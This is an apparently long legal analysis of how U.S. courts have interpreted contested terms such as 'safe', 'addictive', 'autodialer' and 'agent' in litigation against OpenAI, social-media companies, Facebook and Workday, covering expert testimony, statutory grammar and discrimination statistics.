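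State claims that a company deceived consumers avoid most of the problems in the private suits. The state has to prove that the company's statements were misleading, but generally not that ChatGPT is a product or that a better design existed. "Safe" therefore means what a reasonable consumer would have understood by it, and the evidence covers OpenAI's public image as well as its software. Bernard and Hendrix list its nonprofit status, a pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, and the age ratings of 12 and 13 that it claimed for its app.

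OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). On that view, a safe chatbot is one with better safeguards than its rivals. The attorneys general mean something closer to a chatbot that doesn't coach people to hurt themselves, and an ordinary parent could understand "safe" either way.

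*Garcia* included a smaller claim of the same kind. Conway let it proceed because some characters insisted they were real people and others carried labels such as "Psychologist". A judge can check those statements against the facts. "Safe" is vaguer, and companies often defend such words as sales talk that nobody takes literally. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state has its own consumer protection law and its own courts. Nine judges could rule differently on nearly the same sentences about ChatGPT, and no court below the U.S. Supreme Court could review all nine rulings.

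## "Addictive" design: the same question before two courts

The chatbot suits borrow much of their argument from earlier social media cases, in which young people claim that the apps themselves, and not only the posts on them, harmed them. These cases are a good test of consistency because two judges have handled them at the same time, with much the same research and the same defendants, Meta (Facebook and Instagram), Google (YouTube), ByteDance (TikTok) and Snap (Snapchat). Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the California state suits in Los Angeles, which young users and their parents brought. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal suits in Oakland, where the plaintiffs include school districts and states. The federal suits are in a multidistrict litigation, which sends similar cases from around the country to one judge.

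The main claims are for negligence, so "addictive" is not part of any legal test. The word is used to describe how the apps work, and expert witnesses supply most of its meaning.

### What the experts meant by "addiction"

The Los Angeles plaintiffs offered eleven experts on general causation, the question of whether a product can cause a kind of harm, rather than whether it harmed a particular person. The companies asked Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court to exclude all eleven. On September 22, 2025, she excluded one and limited the testimony of three.

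| Expert | Background | Main term and its meaning | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Lembke | Addiction psychiatry | "Addiction": compulsive use despite harm | Admitted |
| Kara Bagot | Child psychiatry | Addiction, overuse, problematic use and compulsive use are equivalent | Admitted, except on the companies' intent and knowledge |
| Dimitri Christakis | Pediatrics | Addiction and problematic use: disorders defined partly by compulsive use | Admitted |
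| Ramin Mojtabai | Psychiatric epidemiology | Addiction and problematic use, as causes of depression, anxiety and other harms | Admitted |
| Drew Cingel | Communication research | "Problematic use": lost sleep, inability to stop, damaged relationships | Admitted |
| Eva Telzer | Neuroscience | "Heavy use": habitual checking that interferes with daily life | Admitted |
| Jean Twenge | Psychology | Harm: low "psychological well-being" | Admitted |
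| Gary Goldfield | Research scientist | "Problematic use" and a wide range of mental harms | Admitted, except on what the companies knew |
| Arturo Béjar | Former Meta engineer | "Excessive use" | Admitted on design, not on mental illness |
| Lotte Rubaek | Clinical psychology | Harm: self-injury, eating disorders, suicide | Excluded |

The companies filed no separate motion against the eleventh expert, Stuart Murray. The Law.com report *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) puts the number allowed to testify at ten.

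Lembke (2025) gave the fullest definition in *Expert Report of Anna Lembke*. She called addiction a "chronic, relapsing, and remitting brain disease" that appears as compulsive use despite harmful consequences. She identified it by four signs (loss of control, compulsion, craving and consequences), together with tolerance and withdrawal. She took these from the criteria for substance use disorders in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and said a patient need not meet all of them.

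The companies argued that this definition would cover almost any pleasure. A lawyer asked Lembke at her deposition about someone who runs three miles every other day and gets irritable after missing a run. She said she would not diagnose an addiction, because nothing in the example suggested compulsive use or harmful consequences, and irritability alone would not be enough. Her definition therefore has a threshold, but the clinician decides where it lies. She did not say how many signs, or how severe, would distinguish an addicted teenager from one who likes Instagram a lot.

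The other experts did not all measure the same thing. Twenge relied on studies of hours per day. Telzer said that "heavy use" was not tied to any amount of time, and Christakis said that time alone could not show whether an experience was harmful. Cingel thought even two minutes a day could do harm at a time when the user should be asleep. Bagot treated "problematic use" as a disorder. Kuhl ruled that Cingel, who is not a psychologist, could not define a medical diagnosis, so he could use the phrase only for a pattern of behavior. She did not require the experts to agree on a definition, and under *Sargon* she could not choose one for them.

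### Why Judge Kuhl admitted most of the testimony

The companies' most direct objection was that neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, lists social media addiction. Kuhl held that this alone was no reason to exclude an expert who believes the condition exists. The companies could raise it in cross-examination.

Judge Kuhl relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a railroad worker exposed to diesel exhaust died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts because no study linked exhaust to that cancer. A California appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may infer a cause from the whole body of evidence, even if a leading cancer agency has not done so. By the same reasoning, Kuhl let the social media experts disagree with a 2024 National Academies report, which concluded that the research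 did not show social media changing adolescent health at the population level.

The analogy is imperfect because everyone in *Garner* agreed on what lymphoma was and argued about its cause, whereas the social media companies disputed that the alleged illness existed. Kuhl answered that the experts also blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and other familiar conditions, so their testimony did not depend on the DSM-5 listing an addiction.

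Several experts used the Bradford Hill criteria, nine factors that epidemiologists consider to judge whether a statistical association reflects a cause. They include the strength of the association, its consistency across studies and whether the supposed cause came before the effect. The companies objected that Goldfield and Mojtabai had applied the criteria to many mental harms at once. A federal judge in New York had criticized the same approach in suits claiming that acetaminophen taken during pregnancy causes autism and ADHD. Kuhl distinguished that case because its plaintiffs sought money for two specific diagnoses, while the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of emotional harm. Her distinction is reasonable, but it means that a plaintiff who describes the injury more vaguely can use a less specific expert.

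Kuhl also seems to have varied which side had to prove reliability. For most of the experts, she asked whether the companies had shown that a method was unreliable, and usually found that they had not. But for Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats children who injure themselves, Kuhl wrote that the plaintiffs had to show that the method was reliable. Rubaek had sat on Meta's expert panel on suicide and self-injury, but had written no report and done no systematic review of the research. The exclusion is easy to defend, since there was no method for the companies to attack. In a closer case, though, the burden of proof could decide the outcome, and Rule 702 expressly puts it on the side offering the expert.

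### Infinite scroll and the posts it displays

The companies relied on Section 230, which generally shields them from liability for what their users post. They argued that no expert could separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the posts, because people scroll only when there are posts to see.

Kuhl thought this was the wrong question. Almost no injury from social media would happen without posts, but she held that Section 230 doesn't protect a company merely because the harm wouldn't have occurred without content. If a feature's design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company could be liable for negligence, even if harmful posts contributed. Jurors would have to exclude any harm that the posts alone had caused. Kuhl conceded that this might not be easy, but compared it to deciding how much of a fired worker's depression came from losing the job and how much from a divorce.

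Kuhl applied the distinction to infinite scroll, a feed that never stops loading posts, in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). The plaintiff, K.G.M., said that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led her to watch content. Kuhl answered that a feature that "impelled a user to continue to consume content" could itself cause harm. Because K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, and Meta had not objected, Kuhl left the question of cause to the jury.

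Meta also argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about how to organize other people's posts. Kuhl replied that the claim concerned features that affect how users interact with the app regardless of what the posts contain, and that endless scroll is unlike a publisher's choice of what to include in a collection.

Kuhl's legal distinction is clear enough, but some of the scientific support for it is weak. Bagot could not name a study that had shown two groups the same posts with different features, which would separate the effects of design from those of content. Kuhl reasoned that when researchers find harm without looking at what the participants viewed, this "tends to suggest" that the design caused it, but that doesn't follow. If upsetting posts are common on every platform, people who spend more time there will see more of them, and a study that ignores content would find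 more harm among heavy users even if infinite scroll were harmless.

Other evidence supports the plaintiffs better. Telzer had worked on a study of how adolescents' brains respond to social feedback, and Béjar had used Meta's own usage data to build tools for limiting excessive use. Kuhl also pointed out that the companies' internal documents contained the phrase "problematic use".

### The K.G.M. verdict

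Meta had asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Judge Kuhl refused because California's summary judgment procedure generally doesn't let a judge remove one issue from a claim that will go to trial anyway. The negligence and failure-to-warn claims therefore went forward with their features kept together, including YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

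Snap and then TikTok settled in January 2026, leaving Meta and YouTube as the only defendants when jury selection began, according to Law360's *In re* page on the litigation. The jury found against both in March. *Public School Districts and Social Media Addiction*, a commentary from the Washington think tank AEI, puts the total award at $6 million in compensatory and punitive damages. To award punitive damages under California law, the jurors must have found clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

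The jurors did not have to define "addictive". Under the standard Kuhl set out before the trial, a company was liable if it was negligent in designing or operating its platform and its negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injury. She described the injury as becoming addicted "or otherwise engaged in social media use" in a harmful way. A juror who accepted Lembke's view of addiction as a brain disease and a juror who thought K.G.M. just couldn't put her phone down could both find for K.G.M. The failure-to-warn claim required even less agreement about the word. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a *60 Minutes* program and would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier.

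The verdict does not bind the next jury. Before the second bellwether trial in the state proceeding, a Los Angeles judge barred part of a late expert analysis from Snap but admitted newly produced data on user accounts (Daily Journal, *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial*, 2026). A bellwether trial is a test case that helps the parties value the remaining claims.

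### The federal court's list of features

Gonzalez Rogers sorted the features in an earlier ruling on a motion to dismiss, then applied that list in the *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The plaintiff, the school district of Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, wanted the companies to pay for the disruption that students' compulsive use caused. Gonzalez Rogers's list conflicts with Kuhl's rulings on some of the most important features.

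| Feature | State court | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Feed with no end | Can support a claim | Barred |
| Algorithms that promote addictive engagement | Experts may blame them | Barred |
| Timing of notifications | Experts may blame it | Barred |
| Posts that disappear | Experts may blame them | Barred |
| Filters that alter photos | Experts may blame them | Can support a claim |
| Weak age checks | Experts may criticize them | Can support a claim |
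| Weak parental controls | Experts may criticize them | Can support a claim |

Only the first row is a direct contradiction, because letting an expert blame a feature is a smaller step than holding that the feature can support a claim. Both judges applied the same federal law, but Kuhl treated an endless feed as a way of holding the user's attention, while Gonzalez Rogers put it among the features that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects. The cases go to different appeals courts, so only the U.S. Supreme Court could settle the matter for both.

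In the Breathitt case, nearly all the claims Gonzalez Rogers allowed concern missing safeguards, while she barred most claims about the features that supposedly make the apps hard to put down. The school district may claim, for example, that the companies should have offered optional limits on screen time, but not that limits should have been on by default. This makes its argument awkward, because its own evidence included a Meta projection that more than 99 percent of teenage Instagram users would not use the company's time-limiting feature. The projection helps to show that Meta knew the feature would fail, but it also suggests that another optional limit would not have changed much in Breathitt's classrooms.

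The district has a stronger case on age checks. In a 2021 survey, 19.2 percent of Breathitt's sixth graders said they checked social media every couple of minutes. Many sixth graders are under 13, the platforms' minimum age, and jurors could infer that a working age check would have kept them off.

This order has less technical support for the word "addictive" than there was in Los Angeles. Gonzalez Rogers mostly wrote of "compulsive" and "problematic" use without defining either term, and she relied partly on school staff for evidence that students behaved this way. A counselor swore that students were "unable to regulate or control their use", which is close to the first of Lembke's signs, though the counselor was describing daily work in a school, not making a diagnosis.

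Evidence about the barred features may still reach a federal jury. Gonzalez Rogers had declined to hold that Section 230 blocks a failure-to-warn claim about addiction, whichever feature causes it. She also said she would assess evidence about barred features under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. The two juries might therefore hear similar testimony about scrolling but receive different instructions on how to use it.

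All the features in the table are older than generative AI. A feed algorithm arranges posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot produces its own words, so in the ChatGPT cases the disagreement over Section 230 may matter less and the one over the First Amendment could matter more.

### How the federal court treated the experts

The companies raised largely the same objections in both courts, arguing that the experts had over-extrapolated from the research and ignored other explanations. MLex's *Social media companies argue for excluding experts in US social media suit* (2025) summarizes an additional argument they made in Oakland, that the experts had disregarded Gonzalez Rogers's "feature-by-feature" rulings. Their challenge should have been stronger there, because those rulings excluded the endless feeds and algorithms that Kuhl's experts had blamed.

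She nevertheless admitted much of the general causation testimony, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), which summarizes an article by three of the firm's lawyers. They think she misapplied the 2023 amendment by leaving reliability to the jury, and they contrast her with judges who recently excluded experts in litigation over Sig Sauer pistols and the blood-pressure drug valsartan. The firm is advising defense lawyers, so its criticism is not neutral, but Judge Bloom's treatment of Moore's undocumented interviews in *Benavides* could be criticized on similar grounds.

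Federal Rule 702 and California's *Sargon* standard produced broadly similar results for the plaintiffs' causation experts. This is limited evidence of consistency, since there were few experts and they drew on overlapping research. The school district also needed witnesses with no counterpart in Los Angeles. *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused in February 2026 to block six experts on disruption and costs. One of them, Robert Klein, had asked teachers how many minutes of teaching they lost each day to "social media (e.g., Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, etc.)". The companies complained that this wording covered other platforms too, but Gonzalez Rogers thought jurors could reasonably conclude that the teachers had mainly considered the five that Klein named.

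Klein's survey mattered because lost time made up most of the district's claim for past losses, at $2.2 million to $3.0 million, compared with about $65,000 in direct expenses. Klein asked the teachers about social media in general, not about any feature on the federal list. Gonzalez Rogers accepted this because Kentucky law requires only that a defendant's conduct be a substantial cause of the harm. The district's count of its losses did not have to separate design from content, though that distinction had determined which claims survived.

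On March 30, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers barred the companies from presenting expert testimony at the Breathitt trial, then scheduled for June, that social media isn't harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The companies could still cross-examine the plaintiffs' experts about the limits of the research, but that is less persuasive than having a scientist contradict those experts before the jury.

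### The states' case against Meta

A coalition of 29 states had its own suit before Gonzalez Rogers, alleging that Facebook and Instagram are intentionally addictive. She denied Meta's motion for summary judgment in late June 2026, according to *29 States Head to Trial Against Meta After Social Media Addiction Judge* (2026), and in July she allowed the states' damages expert to testify. Law360 reported plans for an August trial with an eight-member advisory jury. The judge does not have to follow an advisory jury's verdict and must state her own findings, on the record or in an opinion. In those findings, she could have explained what "addictive" meant and which evidence proved it, which the K.G.M. verdict did not do.

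Meta settled with the states in August 2026. A settlement can set out what a company must change without anyone deciding whether its apps are addictive. A court that later enforces such an agreement has to interpret the parties' words, which may not mean what Lembke, Kuhl or Gonzalez Rogers meant by them.

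## "Autodialer" and "agent": statutory words that judges settle themselves

Judges usually decide what a word in a statute means, because interpreting the text is a question of law, and they give written reasons. The juries that found against Toyota, Tesla and Meta never had to explain what they understood by "defective" or "negligent". The U.S. Supreme Court has interpreted "automatic telephone dialing system", the legal name for an autodialer. So far, only a trial judge has interpreted "agent", a word that may make a seller of AI hiring software liable for discrimination.

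### Why a stored list mattered

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991, when telemarketers used machines that generated telephone numbers at random or in sequence. These machines could ring emergency lines and hospital rooms, or tie up every line in an office at once. The act bars most autodialer calls to cell phones unless the person called has consented. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Answers the Call* (2021) explains that the ban also covers text messages.

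*Supreme Court Sides With Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban* (Levenson, 2021) gives the statutory definition of an autodialer, which is equipment with the capacity to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called" and to dial them. After the word "called" come a comma and the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator", which is ambiguous. If it describes only "produce", any system that stores a list of customers and dials them automatically is an autodialer. If it also describes "store", a company that texts its own customer list is probably safe, because it uses no generator.

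By the 2010s most businesses were calling numbers from lists, so a lot of money depended on the answer. A person can recover $500 for each illegal call without proving any loss, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or willfully. There is no overall cap. A shop that texted 100,000 customers twice without proper consent could owe $100 million. JD Supra describes two decades of class actions that together sought billions of dollars.

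For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the act, read the definition broadly, and most trial judges considered themselves bound by that reading. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the FCC's latest version as unreasonably broad, partly because it seemed to cover every smartphone. Judges elsewhere then had to interpret the definition themselves. Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago a few months before she joined the Supreme Court, said the wording was "enough to make a grammarian throw down her pen". Her court and those in Philadelphia and Atlanta required a number generator, while appeals courts in San Francisco, New York and Cincinnati decided that dialing from a stored list was enough.

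### The grammar of *Facebook v. Duguid*

Facebook had an optional security feature that texted users when someone logged in to their account from an unknown device. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) reports that Noah Duguid received several of these texts in 2014, though he had no Facebook account. He may have had a phone number that once belonged to a user. The trial judge dismissed his proposed class action because he had not alleged that Facebook generated numbers randomly or in sequence. The San Francisco appeals court revived it.

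All nine justices sided with Facebook on April 1, 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Facebook Inc. v. Duguid*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion held that a device counts as an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Shanor points out in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that this limits the definition to a technology that is becoming obsolete.

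Sotomayor began with the series-qualifier canon, a rule of thumb that a modifier at the end of a list of parallel verbs normally applies to all of them. In the autodialer definition, "store" and "produce" share one object, the telephone numbers, and a comma separates the modifier from the whole group. Duguid's lawyers relied on the competing last-antecedent canon, which attaches a modifier to whatever comes just before it. Sotomayor answered that the words just before it were "telephone numbers to be called", so that canon would not attach the modifier to "produce" either.

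One of Duguid's lawyers was Bryan Garner, a lexicographer who had co-written the book from which Sotomayor took the series-qualifier canon. In his brief, quoted by NBC Connecticut, he argued that the comma means readers should look further back in the sentence but doesn't show "how far back".

She also thought Duguid's reading would produce absurd results. Ordinary cell phones store numbers and can dial them, so their owners might owe damages for using speed dial or an automatic reply. Duguid suggested that courts could exclude devices that need enough human involvement, but the Court declined to make judges decide "how much automation is too much".

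Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but objected to treating the series-qualifier canon as a rule. If someone at a Super Bowl party "ate, drank, and cheered raucously", nobody supposes that the eating was raucous. National Law Review (2021) read his separate opinion as a warning that context matters more than inflexible rules. Alito proposed that researchers could test such canons by searching large collections of text to see how people use modifiers. *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon* (Crews, 2021) argues that Alito was right to doubt the canon.

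Technical evidence played a small part in the decision, and it came from a brief by trade groups that supported Facebook. Sotomayor conceded that it sounds odd to "store" numbers using a number generator. Citing the brief, she wrote that it is less odd to an engineer, because the patent office had issued patents for devices that did this as early as 1988. The case had ended at the motion to dismiss, so no expert had testified about dialing equipment or been cross-examined. An expert hired to tell a jury the same thing would have had to satisfy Rule 702.

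### What the decision left open

The next argument was over a technical footnote in the Court's opinion. To show that "store" and "produce" could mean different things, Sotomayor wrote that an autodialer might use a random number generator to choose the order in which it picks numbers from an existing list. Plaintiffs pointed out that many marketing programs do roughly that. If the footnote meant what it seemed to, texting a customer list with software that shuffled it first could still be illegal.

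Appeals courts have mostly rejected the idea that software counts as an autodialer because it orders or picks stored phone numbers at random. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the generator has to create telephone numbers, so a program that assigns random or sequential labels to stored contacts does not qualify. The Eighth Circuit ruled the same year that software picking recipients at random from a database does not "produce" their numbers, and the Second Circuit sided with *Borden* in 2024. These courts gave the Supreme Court's main holding in *Facebook v. Duguid* more weight than the example in its footnote. That seems sensible, since the footnote would otherwise have brought back most of the cases that the holding had ended.

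The word "capacity" can still raise questions that need expert testimony. In *Panzarella v. Navient* (2022), the plaintiffs argued that a student-loan company's calling system could generate random numbers through its database software, even though the company had called numbers on file. Settling that dispute would need experts to explain what the software can do and which software is part of the calling system. The Third Circuit avoided the question by holding that the company was not liable unless it had used that ability to make the calls.

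The ban on calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, which does not depend on the use of an autodialer, also stayed in force. State legislators could still write broader definitions. Florida's did so within months, in a 2021 law that covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, but two years later they narrowed it by changing "or" to "and".

### McLaughlin and the agency's reading

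*Duguid* gave every federal court the same definition of "autodialer". *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) made such agreement harder to reach for the rest of the TCPA. A chiropractic practice had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the act did not cover faxes that arrive through an online service. The trial judge treated this decision as binding and ruled against the plaintiffs on those faxes.

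The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. The Hobbs Act lets a company challenge an FCC order directly in an appeals court soon after the agency issues it, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a trial judge in a later lawsuit can still decide whether the agency read the statute correctly. Judges should give the agency's view appropriate respect but need not adopt it. A year earlier the Court had ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, partly because companies that had relied on settled FCC rules could no longer be sure that a court would honor them.

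Judges began to disagree almost at once. The TCPA lets people on the do-not-call list sue over repeated "telephone calls", and the FCC had long said that texts count. In July 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held that a text message is not a telephone call under that provision, while a federal judge in Oregon held that it is. Judges could also split over AI calls. The FCC ruled in 2024 that an AI-generated voice is "artificial", which brings AI phone calls under the ban, but any trial judge may now examine that ruling afresh.

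Kavanaugh's rule usefully lets either party contest a doubtful agency reading that nobody challenged when it came out, but it also prolongs the period in which the answer depends on which court hears the case. After the FCC's autodialer definition was struck down in 2018, companies faced three years of conflicting rulings before *Duguid*, and the Supreme Court hears only a few statutory disputes of this kind each year.

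### How hiring software became an "agent"

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring websites that run on Workday software, and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

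The federal laws he relied on are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (race and sex), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act. They regulate employers and employment agencies. Workday is neither in the everyday sense, so the suit depended on whether the statutory definitions covered it.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports that the complaint did not state whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. Lin let Mobley try again with a different theory, that Workday was the employers' agent.

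That theory succeeded in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that these words only make employers liable for their agents' actions. Lin rejected the argument because Workday had raised it too late, and because a law that forbids employers to discriminate and counts agents as employers also forbids agents to discriminate.

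Lin then needed a test for who is an agent. Appeals courts elsewhere had found outside companies liable when an employer handed them a job that employers traditionally do. In one of those cases, from 1982, a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin noted that the judges there had considered what the administrator did for the employer, not how it did the work. Employers traditionally handle rejecting applicants, so in her view it made no difference whether a person or a program did it.

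At the hearing she had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be.

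Lin also limited which companies count as agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in the decision. The company that carries a rejection email is not an agent either. Workday was different because Mobley alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others.

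She permanently dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency. The statutes define an agency as someone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees". She took that to mean finding employees, but Mobley had found the openings himself before he reached a Workday page.

Lin's legal test settles the extreme cases but leaves those in between uncertain. Many hiring programs automatically reject applicants under rules the employer typed in, such as requiring a license. Under the spreadsheet example, the vendor of such a program should not be an agent, yet its rejections would also arrive at 1:50 a.m. The timing of Mobley's emails therefore shows that a machine acted, but is little evidence of whose criteria it applied. In her order, Lin assumed his allegations were true and drew on Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". As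 in the Tesla litigation, Workday's marketing helped define the company's legal position.

California has a firmer answer under its own discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable. The case concerned intrusive health questions that a medical screening company asked job applicants. Lin followed *Raines* in June 2026, holding that Workday's liability under the state law does not depend on whether its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also let applicants from other states use that law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

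### Who was "denied a recommendation"

In May 2025 Lin had let the age claim proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims are notified and choose whether to join. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday answered that nobody fitted this description because it makes no recommendations.

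Lin wrote her own definition of being denied a recommendation. An applicant met it if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either sent that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares a résumé with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin did not decide whether "good" was a recommendation, and told the two sides to meet and work out that part of the definition. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported that in July 2025 she refused to exclude applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday bought after Mobley had sued.

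More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, and on November 10 Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective. In filings summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. If Lin agrees, "agent" will keep the meaning she gave it in 2024, but applicants will have to prove separately for each job that Workday was one, which few of them could afford.

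### What the statisticians have to decide

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. His surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A plaintiff has to show a "significant" disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity. No statute specifies how large a disparity must be to be significant, and the Supreme Court has declined to set a number.

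Experts mostly use two tests for differences in selection rates between groups. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as an enforcement guide, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The second test is statistical significance, for which courts commonly ask whether the gap is more than about two standard deviations from what chance would produce.

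The four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance can conflict, especially at Workday's scale. Suppose a tool recommends 10 percent of a million younger applicants and 9.8 percent of a million older ones. The ratio is 98 percent, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is nearly five standard deviations. If a small employer advances 12 of 40 younger applicants and 8 of 40 older ones, the ratio is 67 percent, which fails the rule, but the gap is only about one standard deviation and could well be due to chance. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about drug tests for police officers, a federal appeals court held that a statistically significant gap of only about one percentage point was enough.

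The unfinished definition of "recommendation" affects the result too. In this invented example, the tool has scored 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 younger ones:

| Ratings that count as a recommendation | Over 40 | Under 40 | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" only | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) | 67% |
| "Strong" or "good" | 500 (50%) | 550 (55%) | 91% |

Both gaps are statistically significant, but only the first fails the four-fifths rule, so an expert's choice of where to draw the line partly determines the result.

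Pooling applicants from different employers can also make a tool look biased when it treats both age groups alike. For example, a tool might recommend 10 percent of applicants at one employer and 50 percent at another, with no difference by age at either. If 800 of 1,000 older applicants apply to the first employer and 800 of 1,000 younger applicants apply to the second, the combined rates are 18 percent for older applicants and 42 percent for younger ones. Lin accepted in 2025 that statistics could prove the overall effect of a common policy even if the effect varied between employers. An expert would still need to compare applicants for similar jobs.

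Mobley's record of failed applications persuaded Lin at the pleading stage, but it can't show why he was rejected. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, fewer than one person in 2,000 would fail 100 times in a row. But applicants' chances differ enormously, and a long run of failures doesn't show whether race, age, disability or something else explains it.

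The plaintiffs may not have the data for a better analysis. Workday says their expert did not study age, because the records exchanged in discovery do not contain it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin had suggested using graduation years instead. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, she said in January 2026 that the evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Workday presented evidence that the lawyers had not subpoenaed any of its customers, although they had a list of them.

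Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applicants are rejected or hear nothing anyway. The useful figure is how often older and younger applicants advanced at each kind of employer.

In a statement quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), Workday said that it rigorously tests its tools to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Law360 reported in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs' expert cannot examine it. Courts generally do not let a party withhold privileged material and also rely on it, so Workday may be unable to show the jury the favorable results.

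Even if the plaintiff proves a disparity, the defendant can answer under the ADEA that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age". This defense uses the same word that gives juries so much freedom in negligence cases, and the parties will need evidence on whether matching skills to a job posting is reasonable.

### How far each word has settled

Congress wrote the autodialer definition in 1991, and the Supreme Court settled its central meaning 30 years later. About 17 months after Mobley filed his complaint, Judge Lin held that hiring software could make its vendor an agent. Her ruling has much less authority than the Supreme Court's, because no other judge has to follow it and the appeals court above her has not decided whether a software vendor can be an employer's agent under the federal statutes.

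Appeals courts already disagree on a second statutory question in the same lawsuit, whether the ADEA lets job applicants, as well as employees, sue over disparate impact. Those in Chicago and Atlanta have held that it does not. Lin ruled for the applicants again in March 2026. HR Dive reports that Workday pointed to Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the law, and that Lin thought the end of *Chevron* deference did not undermine earlier rulings in applicants' favor. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summed up the order as "not much, carry on", but it does matter for consistency between courts. A 55-year-old in Chicago who could not bring this claim in a federal court at home can join Mobley's collective in San Francisco, in Workday's legal home state.

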